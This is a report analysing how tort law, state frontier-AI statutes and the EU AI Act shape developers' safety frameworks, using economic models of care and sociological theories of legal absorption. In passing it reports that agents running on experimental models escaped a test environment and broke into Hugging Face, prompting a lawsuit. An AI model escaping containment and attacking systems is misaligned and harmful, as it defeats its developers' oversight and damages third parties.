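# Does Legal Liability Shape AI Developers' Internal Safety Frameworks, and How?

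## The question, the legal duties and the safety frameworks

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 most of these companies have published a safety framework, which is a written policy on how the company assesses severe risks from its models and responds to them. Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily, but legislators in California, New York and Illinois have since made them a legal requirement. The European Union requires developers to assess and reduce severe risks, and its voluntary code of practice commits the companies that sign it to write a framework. Injured users and state attorneys general have also sued developers under much older law.

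Liability means being legally answerable for harm or for breach of a duty, through damages, penalties or court orders. A developer that fears liability may test its models more thoroughly, and it may also ask its lawyers to rewrite its safety framework so that it promises less. Both would be effects of liability on safety frameworks, but only the testing would make anyone safer, so the question has to cover what companies do as well as what they publish.

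### What a safety framework contains

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed its then-current models at level 2. A model would count as level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic committed to hold back any such model until stricter security and release safeguards were in place. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had done so by February 2025.

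The documents differ in wording and strictness but have much the same parts. OpenAI's first version, for example, named four risk categories: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and the model's ability to act autonomously. For each, it described capability thresholds on a scale from low to critical. Staff were to test each model against the scale, with and without safeguards. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards, and would develop a model further only if it scored high or lower. An internal advisory group made recommendations, the company's leadership decided, and the board could overrule the decision.

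Each company set its own thresholds, chose the tests, interpreted the results and decided whether a model had crossed one of those thresholds. The developers have since revised their frameworks, some of them several times. These revisions become important once a statute makes the current version binding.

### The kinds of liability

Tort law, which lets injured people sue whoever wrongfully caused their injury, applied to AI developers before any legislature regulated them. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that under American law everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property. A developer owes that duty to anyone its work foreseeably endangers, customer or not.

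Negligence is the failure to take that care, and a claimant has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Take one of the three authors' own examples. Researchers testing a model prompt it to write a computer worm; the worm gets through the company's containment and damages millions of machines. The company owed a duty to the machines' owners because it could foresee the danger to them. It breached the duty if a careful developer would have built better containment. Causation has two parts, as Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains: the damage would not have happened but for the breach, and it was not too remote or unforeseeable a result. The ruined machines are the damage. (The example dates from May 2024. In July 2026 agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so it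 no longer takes much imagination.)

A negligence claim requires actual damage. Choi gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The police may issue a ticket, but no one can sue for negligence. Similarly, no one can sue a developer for negligence if its containment fails but its engineers catch the worm before it does any damage. Courts also tend to reject claims for purely financial losses, such as lost profits, that don't result from injury or property damage.

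Product liability falls on the maker of a defective product. A buyer whose new heater catches fire because of a faulty weld can recover damages without proving that anyone at the factory was careless. Lawyers call this strict liability, but Choi, and separately van der Merwe and colleagues, caution that the label overstates how strict it is, since American courts now decide much of product liability by asking what was reasonable. A separate strict liability rule covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier development could conceivably qualify, but courts are reluctant to add new activities to this category.

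Public nuisance is interference with something a community shares, such as a tannery fouling a town's river. The usual remedy is a court order to stop the interference and repair the harm, which can change a company's practices more than having to pay damages does. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used this old claim in a new way when he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI's way of testing its models endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer.

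The other half of the suit rests on consumer-protection law. A company that falsely tells the public it watches its experiments constantly may have broken California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, plus restitution and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. The size of the penalty would therefore depend on how the court counts violations. Safety frameworks can expose companies to such claims because they are public statements about what a company does, and more precise statements are easier to prove false.

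Finally, a statutory penalty is a sum that a legislature sets for breaching a particular duty. Under California's frontier AI statute, for example, a large developer that reports a critical safety incident after the fifteen-day deadline risks a penalty of up to $1 million, even if the delay harmed nobody.

It is still uncertain how far the older kinds of liability apply to AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues surveyed the law in 2024 and found little or no case law on developers of general-purpose models. Courts had mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it was built into a physical one, and Choi adds that "product" is an odd word for a system that teams of people manage and adjust in real time. Choi also reports substantial doubt that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects online services from suits over what their users post, covers text that a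 model generates.

Misuse by third parties may be the hardest open question. If a criminal uses a model to write malware, the developer will argue that the criminal broke the chain of causation, but this argument generally works only if the crime was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that expert warnings and the companies' own acknowledgement of the danger make it harder to call such misuse unforeseeable. A framework with a published threshold for help with biological weapons is such an acknowledgement. However, some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, and each of the fifty states has its own tort law. Courts are also slow to resolve these questions because the parties settle the vast majority of viable claims before judgment.

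### Custom and company policy as evidence of care

If a negligence claim does reach a jury, the jurors have to decide what a careful developer would have done, and they would naturally look at what other developers do. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence.

A company that follows industry custom can still be held liable. The leading American authority is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast ran into a gale off New Jersey and lost two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so neither crew heard the weather warnings that had sent other vessels to shelter. Hardly any tug owners supplied them at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable. He reasoned that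 common practice is usually a fair guide to prudence, but that a whole trade can be slow to adopt a cheap and available device, and that courts must decide what care requires.

Choi applies the rule to AI, arguing that a developer cannot excuse itself by pointing to industry standards if the entire industry takes too few precautions. The law would not, however, expect it to adopt new research that is not yet established in practice. Following a safety framework can therefore be evidence of reasonable care, but it does not rule out liability. Once most large developers test whether their models can help with cyberattacks, a company that skips the test will have to justify that choice, while a company that runs it can present the test to a jury but may still be found liable.

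Choi also suggests that customary care, the standard by which courts judge doctors, may suit the field better, at least while methods are changing so fast. Under that standard, a doctor who follows an established school of practice, even a minority one, has taken due care. The ordinary rule, from *The T.J. Hooper*, does not let an industry set its own standard. If courts applied customary care to AI developers, industry practice would come close to defining the legal standard, and developers would have a much stronger interest in what that practice is.

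A company's private rules are weaker evidence than an industry's custom. American courts commonly let a jury hear that a defendant broke its own policy, but most decline to treat the breach as negligence in itself, partly because that would encourage companies to have lax rules or none. Evidence of a breach can still hurt a company, and in his complaint Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies as part of his case that its public assurances were misleading.

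### The statutes that make a framework binding

The newer statutes go further and make it an offence in itself for a company to depart from its own framework. They impose what this report calls a "framework duty", a statutory duty to write, publish and follow a safety framework that the developer designs itself.

California's law came first, after a stricter bill failed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, describes Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of that bill, SB 1047. SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, with penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 per cent for repeat offences. Its successor, SB 53, has no such ban. According to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI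 models* (2025), Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The main duty falls on "large frontier developers". The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines these as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, outside assessment, the security of unreleased models, incident response, and the risks of the company's internal use of its models. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,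 or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape from the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 lets each company decide what its thresholds should be and how good its safeguards must be. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though a statement made reasonably and in good faith is exempt. The company may also change its framework, including to drop a commitment that has become inconvenient, provided it publishes the new text with a justification within 30 days.

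The penalties are small. One million dollars is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company the main duty covers, and only the attorney general can sue for it. If SB 53 puts much financial pressure on developers, it more likely does so through other laws. Courts often treat breach of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, but whether an injured person could use a breach of SB 53 this way is an open question. SB 53 also leaves all rights and remedies under existing law untouched, so it is not a safe harbour (a rule that reduces or removes liability for those who meet a stated standard).

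The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is nearly a copy of California's law. It has the same thresholds and the same ten topics, but a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, while in California it need only describe how it "approaches" them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and signed the amendments that gave it its current form on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office can make rules, including rules that require further reporting, and the large developers pay its costs.

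Illinois followed in the first week of July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act has the same structure but adds a major requirement that an independent third party audit each large developer's compliance every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The developer must keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. California's legislators had dropped a similar audit requirement from SB 53. Of the three laws, only the Illinois act gives someone the job of checking, before anything goes wrong, whether staff follow the framework.

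The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a status it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The safety chapter of the July 2025 Code of Practice commits signatories to write a framework, follow it and give it to the European Commission. The Act itself does not call for one. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a provider that does not sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. The Act's duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and under the Act as adopted the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaching them since 2 August 2026.

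| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main coverage | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Same as California | Large frontier developers, over $500 million revenue | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; Department of Financial Services for filings and fees | Attorney General | European Commission |
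| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, by type of harm |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; some duties, including audits, 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

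The New York and Illinois legislatures expressly ruled out private suits under the new acts. Europe, by contrast, has widened the scope for private claims. The revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, through national laws that each member state has to pass. It defines software, including AI systems, as a product, which settles for Europe a question that American courts still dispute. People can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of personal data files without proving fault. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and may presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. A developer's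 safety records, or the lack of them, could therefore decide a case.

### Four responses to liability

A developer might respond to these legal duties by changing nothing, perhaps because it already does what the law requires, or because a lawsuit seems unlikely or would cost too little to matter. It might adopt an internalised practice, meaning a safety measure that affects its decisions and that it would keep even if no outsider could inspect it. It might produce defensive documentation, meaning records or rules intended mainly to reduce legal exposure, whether or not they reduce risk. Or it might try to change or avoid the law.

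Developers could respond in several ways to SB 53's requirement that they describe how they manage risks from internal use of their own models. One might already monitor its internal agents and simply write down what it does. A second might build a monitoring system because of the statute, find that it catches real problems, and let it halt experiments. A third might ask its lawyers for a paragraph about "appropriate measures" that no later event could contradict. A fourth might lobby to have the requirement removed. The first three might publish nearly identical text, so an observer cannot tell from the frameworks alone which response produced them. It would help to know whether the monitoring has ever stopped or delayed anything the company wanted to do.

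California's Assembly committee lists amendments to SB 53 made "to address opposition concerns", including ones that removed the audit requirement, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and added the exception for good-faith statements. Trade groups opposed the bill or asked for changes, while Anthropic supported it. The committee does not say who secured which amendment, so the list is evidence that opposition won concessions, but not about any particular developer.

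The responses also overlap, and one can turn into another. Engineers can come to rely on a record that lawyers asked for, and a good test can decay into a form that someone fills in. Rewriting a framework so that it promises less is also defensive documentation. A framework duty creates a direct incentive to do this, because the state penalises a developer for breaking a promise in its framework but not for leaving one out.

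### Why cause is hard to show

A developer that tightens its safeguards after a lawsuit may have done so for other reasons, as the months after the Hugging Face attack illustrate. OpenAI published a report on the attack on 26 August 2026. Bonta announced his investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued in mid-November. By then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the company had called the attack a "warning shot" and pledged to invest more in safety. Although the pledge came before the suit, the prospect of liability could have prompted it, since any competent lawyer would have seen a suit coming in July. But customers, reporters and legislators were also asking questions, and staff who joined the company because they worry about dangerous AI had just watched a version of it happen. OpenAI's own explanation,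 given by a spokesman in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), is that it has been working to understand and address misaligned behaviour by its models. We would expect more safeguards in the same few months under any of these explanations.

Competition also makes the effect of liability harder to identify, because it can strengthen or weaken a framework. A business customer may prefer the developer with the safer record, while a rival's faster release schedule is a reason to cut testing short. If a framework stays the same after a new law, liability may have had no effect, or it may have prevented commercial pressure from weakening the framework.

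A before-and-after comparison does not solve this problem. Tort law applied to the developers from the day they opened, so there is no period without liability to serve as a baseline. The frameworks also came before the legal duties to have them. In SB 53, California's legislature found that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, and then required much of what the companies were already doing. A close match between a company's framework and the statute may therefore mean that the legislature copied the industry. Comparing companies is no easier, because the three American acts cover the large developers as a group, and the firms below the thresholds differ from them in size, money and the power of their models.

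Much of the relevant conduct is also hidden from the public. Developers may redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets or security, and in California and New York the incident reports sent to the state are exempt from public-records requests. A change would be more persuasive evidence if a company made it only where a law applied, or made it after a legal event when little else was happening. Internal documents that give the reason for a decision would be better still. Lawsuits can bring these out through discovery, in which each side can compel the other to hand over relevant documents. But confidentiality protects the advice a company gets from its lawyers, which is where a legal motive is most likely to be written down.

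## Economic models of how liability changes precautions

A simple economic theory predicts that if a company cares only about money and has to pay for the harm it causes, it will take every precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a 1 per cent chance of a $100 billion disaster counts as $1 billion. The theory has important exceptions, and several apply to frontier AI developers.

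### The Hand formula

American judges have a similar test for negligence. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand ruled on a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was away. He reasoned that an owner is negligent if he fails to take a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. Lawyers write this as B < PL and call it the Hand formula. Most precautions make an accident less likely without ruling it out, so P should be the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability.

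Suppose a new model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and stronger safeguards costing $200 million would cut the chance to 0.5 per cent. Expected harm would fall from $1 billion to $500 million. This $500 million benefit to society exceeds the cost of the safeguards, so a developer that omits them is negligent under the formula.

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) gives the general version. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm. The socially optimal spending, x*, minimises the sum of care and expected harm, x + p(x)h. Under strict liability the company pays h after every accident, so its expected costs are also x + p(x)h and it chooses x*. Under negligence it pays only if its care falls below the standard set by the court. If that standard is x*, spending less exposes the company to damages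 and spending more gains it nothing, so it again chooses x*.

In the example, the developer would buy the safeguards under either rule. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $1 billion in damages without the safeguards and $700 million in total with them ($200 million for the safeguards and $500 million in damages). Under negligence, it would expect to pay $1 billion without them and only $200 million with them, because a careful developer owes no damages.

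Under strict liability, however, a court only has to measure the harm, while under negligence it must also determine how much care was appropriate and how much the company took. It will miss precautions that it cannot observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. The equivalent at an AI developer might be how seriously an engineer takes an odd test result. A court can establish whether the company ran the test, but it would struggle to judge the engineer's attention. Negligence therefore gives companies a stronger incentive to take precautions that leave a record than to take those that don't.

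### Whether to release the model at all

The risk of accidents depends on how much people drive as well as how carefully, because even a careful driver endangers some pedestrians. Shavell showed in 1980 that a negligence rule leads people to do too much of a risky activity. A driver who takes due care doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, and so ignores them when deciding how much to drive.

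Even with the safeguards, our developer's model carries $500 million of expected harm. Suppose releasing it would bring $400 million in benefits after the cost of the safeguards, all of it profit for the developer. Society would lose $100 million on the release. Under negligence, the careful developer would release the model and keep the $400 million, but under strict liability it would cancel the release.

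In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil points out that when an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking whether a developer used established safety techniques but not whether it should have built such a system at all. For this reason, he favours strict liability.

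Ramakrishnan (2026), a Yale law professor who co-wrote the 2024 survey of tort law and frontier AI, disagrees in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that releasing a dangerous model can itself be careless, and cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 Pennsylvania decision which held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He adds that society tolerates the ordinary risks of driving but not the release of an AI system that might do something terrible and unpredictable. The precedent shows that such a claim is possible, but a general-purpose model with millions of satisfied users would rarely count as too harmful for anyone to use.

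Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it could suppress useful activity. A developer earns a small fee for supplying code that has both legitimate and criminal uses, but could owe enormous damages if the user turns out to be a criminal, so it would refuse such requests too often. Shavell addresses this kind of problem by combining strict liability with a subsidy for beneficial activities. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to refuse a request like this.

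### When the harm exceeds what the company can pay

All of this assumes that the company can pay. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if the damages exceed what it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such a defendant treats any liability larger than its assets as if it were equal to them. Someone with $30,000 loses the same amount whether the judgment is for $30,000 or $100,000.

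Suppose the developer can pay at most $10 billion. The safeguards still halve the chance of a disaster, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but a disaster now costs the developer $10 billion instead of $100 billion. Under strict liability, the safeguards reduce its expected liability by $50 million. Because they cost $200 million, the developer does not adopt them, even though they are worth $500 million to society.

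A negligence rule gives a somewhat stronger incentive, because a company that takes due care escapes liability. The safeguards would then save the developer 1 per cent of $10 billion, or $100 million, which is still less than they cost. For the safeguards to pay for themselves, the developer would need $20 billion under negligence and $40 billion under strict liability.

*On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later reply to Shavell, disputes that ranking. Shavell assumed that care takes effort rather than money. If care costs money, strict liability can produce more of it than negligence. One explanation is that a company that goes bankrupt would have lost the money to its victims anyway, so it is partly spending their money on safety. In our example, this makes the safeguards only about $1 million cheaper because bankruptcy is so unlikely.

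Ramakrishnan, who prefers negligence liability, gives the example of a company with $5 billion that faces a 2 per cent chance of causing $200 billion of harm. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and cuts the chance to 1 per cent, an advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5 per cent, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1 per cent. He concludes that negligence liability gives the company a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive programmes.

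Judging by his figures, the incentive is often too weak. A court applying the Hand formula would require the comprehensive programme, because it is best for society. But rather than spend $200 million on it, the company would prefer to adopt the basic programme for $10 million and accept a 1 per cent chance of losing its $5 billion, for a total expected cost of $60 million. If the court required only the advanced programme, the company would adopt it, since $50 million is less than $60 million. A court may therefore get more safety by setting a lower standard when a company's assets are this small compared with the harm it could cause.

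A company that has already caused more harm than it can pay for has even less to lose. Ramakrishnan warns that it might take on riskier projects while the case is pending to try to earn enough to survive.

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes that courts award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, for near misses. These are harms that the developer can pay for but that reveal a risk of one too large for it to pay for. The developer would then pay for that risk before the larger harm occurs. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes Weil's wider scheme, which also includes strict liability and compulsory insurance.

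Our developer could not pay $90 billion of the $100 billion loss. Without the safeguards, the loss has a 1 per cent chance of occurring, so the developer ignores $900 million in expected harm. Suppose that the same weakness also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a minor incident, and that the safeguards would halve this chance too. If a court charged the developer $9 billion in punitive damages for a minor incident, its expected punitive damages without the safeguards would be $900 million, equal to the harm it ignores. The safeguards would then save it $450 million in punitive damages on top of the original $50 million, and it would buy them.

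The proposal depends on near misses being common. If the minor incident were no more likely than the disaster, the award would have to be $90 billion, which the developer couldn't pay either. In an online discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that his scheme can deter large incidents only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones. A developer might also learn to prevent the minor incidents without reducing the risk of the disaster, so a court would have to judge how closely the two are connected. The court would also have to estimate the disaster's size and probability, and justify a $9 billion award for a minor incident even though American courts generally reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct.

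### Why a company might prefer not to know

A $9 billion penalty for a minor incident would also give a company a powerful reason to hide the incident or avoid looking for it. Ordinary liability can have a similar but weaker effect, because claimants can obtain a company's test results through discovery. They can then use a worrying result as evidence that the company could foresee the danger.

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argued that holding companies liable for their employees' crimes can discourage them from policing their staff. American law can hold a company liable for such crimes even if it tried hard to prevent them. Policing lowers the company's expected penalties by deterring some crimes, but raises them by exposing more of the crimes that still happen. Suppose employees commit ten offences a year and the authorities learn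 of two. If a monitoring team cuts the offences to six but exposes half of those, the company pays three penalties instead of two. A company that cared only about penalties would disband the team, and heavier penalties would give it more reason to do so.

Ramakrishnan argues that tort liability likewise discourages frontier developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. A company that tests its product can show a jury its test records as proof of care. But the same records may help claimants prove that the product caused their injury and that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Makers of cars and chemicals have the same incentive not to investigate or disclose risks, but regulators can compel them to test or report. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for AI, and thinks the problem is worse there because society relies so heavily on developers to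 discover what their models can do.

He reasons from incentives and from experience with toxic substances and other products, which is weaker evidence than a developer's decision to cancel a test would be. He acknowledges that bad publicity would discourage testing even without lawsuits, and that developers are not purely selfish. He also reports that developers sued over their models' dangerous behaviour have claimed in their defence that they took reasonable precautions, and OpenAI has pointed to its testing. Test records can thus help a defendant as well as hurt it, and either effect could be larger.

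Suppose a developer is deciding whether to test a model for a danger that nobody has studied. Without testing, the model has a 2 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of harm, which the developer could afford to pay. Testing the model and fixing any problems found would cost $2 million and halve that chance. Spending the $2 million would spare society $10 million of expected harm, so the developer ought to test.

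Now suppose that claimants would win 90 per cent of the time with test results but only 30 per cent of the time without them, because they would struggle to prove that the harm was foreseeable. Expected damages are $6 million without testing (2 per cent × 30 per cent × $1 billion) and $9 million with it (1 per cent × 90 per cent × $1 billion). Testing itself costs another $2 million, but the developer would prefer not to test even if it were free. Expected damages rise because testing triples the claimants' chance of winning but only halves the chance of harm. In general, testing increases expected damages whenever it raises the claimants' chance of winning by a larger factor than it lowers the chance of harm.

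Three changes in the law would reverse the decision:

| Rule | Expected cost if the developer doesn't test | Expected cost if it tests | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, no duty to test | $6 million | $11 million | No |
| Negligence with a duty to test: claimants win 90% of the time either way | $18 million | $11 million | Yes |
| Strict liability: claimants always win | $20 million | $12 million | Yes |
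| Credit for disclosure: damages fall by 60% if the developer tests and reports the results | $6 million | $5.6 million | Yes |

A duty to test works because the developer no longer benefits from not knowing about a danger. Industry custom already removes some of that benefit, so the incentive to avoid testing should be strongest for dangers that nobody else is looking for. But it is hard to write a rule that requires a company to look for those dangers.

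In the table, strict liability leads the developer to test because foreseeability no longer matters, but claimants still have to prove that the model caused the harm. If they could do so only 30 per cent of the time without the test results, not testing would cost $6 million again and the developer would stop testing. Ramakrishnan thinks that strict liability could make this problem worse. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, victims of a cyberattack will find it harder to show that the attacker used that model than if the developer runs it on its own servers and keeps logs. Strict liability would then reward the riskier kind of release, whereas under negligence a developer that chose it without good reason would at least risk looking careless.

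Credit for disclosure has to be large to make testing worthwhile for the developer. In the example, the developer would be better off not testing if the credit reduced its liability by less than about 56 per cent. Victims' compensation falls by whatever the developer saves.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators consider extra damages for developers that don't take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm they cause, or that don't hire independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable for not hiring evaluators. He doubts that this would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks in advance and give outsiders the power to check. Weil would rely mainly on liability. He argues that legislators disagree too much about AI risk to write good rules, whereas liability lets the companies, which know the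 most, decide which precautions are worthwhile. That argument is much weaker if liability also gives companies a reason to learn less about the risks.

### What the models predict for safety frameworks

A framework duty penalises developers for breaking promises but not for failing to make them. A developer that regrets promising the $200 million safeguards therefore has an incentive to delete the promise, and one that anticipated the problem would have made a vaguer promise initially.

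A negligence rule should lead companies to write down precautions that a jury would recognise, particularly those that competitors also take. Ramakrishnan observes that under negligence a company's general counsel can tell its executives that following best practice offers some protection from ruin. Counsel could not make that argument under strict liability. Negligence therefore gives lawyers more influence over safety and makes the framework more valuable as evidence. That influence would produce some real testing and some defensive documentation, because a jury may be unable to tell them apart.

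These models imply that developers will take the most care over harms that they can afford to pay for and that victims can trace to them. An injury to an individual user meets both conditions better than most of the catastrophes that frameworks address. A company with $10 billion could pay for $1 billion in damage, the threshold in SB 53, so liability should still give it some reason to take care. That incentive weakens as the possible harm grows beyond what the company can pay. The models also imply that developers will test more for dangers the industry already recognises than for new ones.

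These predictions assume that a company knows the probabilities, but nobody has reliable figures for catastrophic AI risks. The essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* claims that managers faced with such extreme costs tend to avoid thinking about them instead of paying for precautions. If so, raising damages would do little to increase precautions, even at a company that could pay. The models above also count only money paid to victims or the state, but Ramakrishnan cites research that found that the damage a lawsuit does to a company's reputation deters more than the payment does.

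The models also treat the company as one person who weighs costs and then acts. But an engineer may decide whether to run a test, a lawyer whether to write up the result, and an executive whether to delay the release, and none of them would personally pay a $10 billion judgment. In standard theory, it doesn't matter whether the law penalises the company or the employee, because they can divide the cost between them by adjusting pay. Pommey (2026) shows that this does not hold when the people responsible for safety cannot afford the penalties, which is true of most employees. A company with every financial reason to be careful still has to get its staff to be careful. Some of them, though, may have joined to make AI safe and would run the test whatever the lawyers advised.

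## Sociological theories of how organisations absorb law

Sociologists of law tend to start with the people who have to work out what a legal rule means for their jobs, whereas the economic models treat liability as a cost that a company compares with other costs. At an AI developer, a lawyer might turn a statute's definition of catastrophic risk into a checklist, a researcher might turn the checklist into a set of tests, and a manager might reduce the test results to one line on a launch form. Each translates the rule into terms they already use. The company's behaviour depends on these translations, so two companies facing the same law and penalties may behave quite differently.

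### Juridification

Juridification is the spread of legal rules, categories and reasoning into activities that people previously organised in other ways. It is a central concern of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's *Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). Habermas contrasts the economy and the state, where money and power coordinate what people do, with the "lifeworld" of families, schools and neighbourhoods, where people coordinate by talking until they understand one another. William Scheuerman describes juridification as Habermas's model case of the "colonization" of the lifeworld by markets and bureaucracies. In *The Poverty of Evolutionism*, the sociologist Erhard Blankenburg (1984) recalls a standard complaint that replacing charity for the poor with enforceable claims gave claimants a right but made their care less personal.

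Habermas objected only to some kinds of law. *Law in Habermas's Theory of Communicative Action* (Deflem, 2008) describes the two roles he gave it, as an "institution" and as a "medium". Law acts as an institution when it sets a framework for an activity but lets the people involved settle matters in their own way. It acts as a medium when it supplies the criteria by which they decide. For example, a law that entitles parents to a hearing before a school expels their child acts as an institution, because the school still makes the decision, whereas a law that lists the offences and fixes the punishment for each acts as a medium.

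Habermas's idea of colonisation fits an AI company awkwardly, because the company already runs on money and hierarchy. But researchers settle some of its safety questions much as Habermas would like, by arguing over the evidence until they agree on whether a strange test result is a sign of danger. A statute that requires this discussion before a release gives it a legal framework. If the people in the meeting stop asking whether the model is dangerous and start asking whether the result is a reportable incident, legal classification has begun to replace that discussion. Habermas would count this as a loss, but it might be an improvement at a company where whoever most wanted to release the product used to get their way.

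### Teubner's case for reflexive law

In *Substantive and Reflexive Elements in Modern Law* (1983), the legal theorist Gunther Teubner built on Habermas's distinction and asked how the state should regulate fields that lawmakers do not understand well. He based his answer on dividing law into three kinds.

Contract law shows the difference between formal, substantive and reflexive law. Under formal law, a court checks whether the parties really agreed, not whether the bargain was a good one. Under substantive law, a legislature or court rewrites the terms to get a particular result, as with a minimum wage. Under reflexive law, the state changes how the parties bargain, for instance by strengthening the weaker side, and then accepts whatever they agree on. In the case of AI, a substantive law would ban the release of models that can help someone build a biological weapon, while a reflexive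 law would require each developer to set up a procedure for deciding which models to release.

Substantive law grew as governments took on the job of correcting markets, and Teubner thinks it has reached its limits. Following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, he describes modern society as a collection of specialised fields, such as science, business, politics and education, each with its own aims and measure of success. These fields have become too complex for outsiders to understand adequately. Lawmakers have a particular difficulty because legal rules must sort events into categories that courts can use, which leaves out much of what matters to the people involved. Their detailed commands to a field therefore rest on a crude model of it, and tend to fail or do damage.

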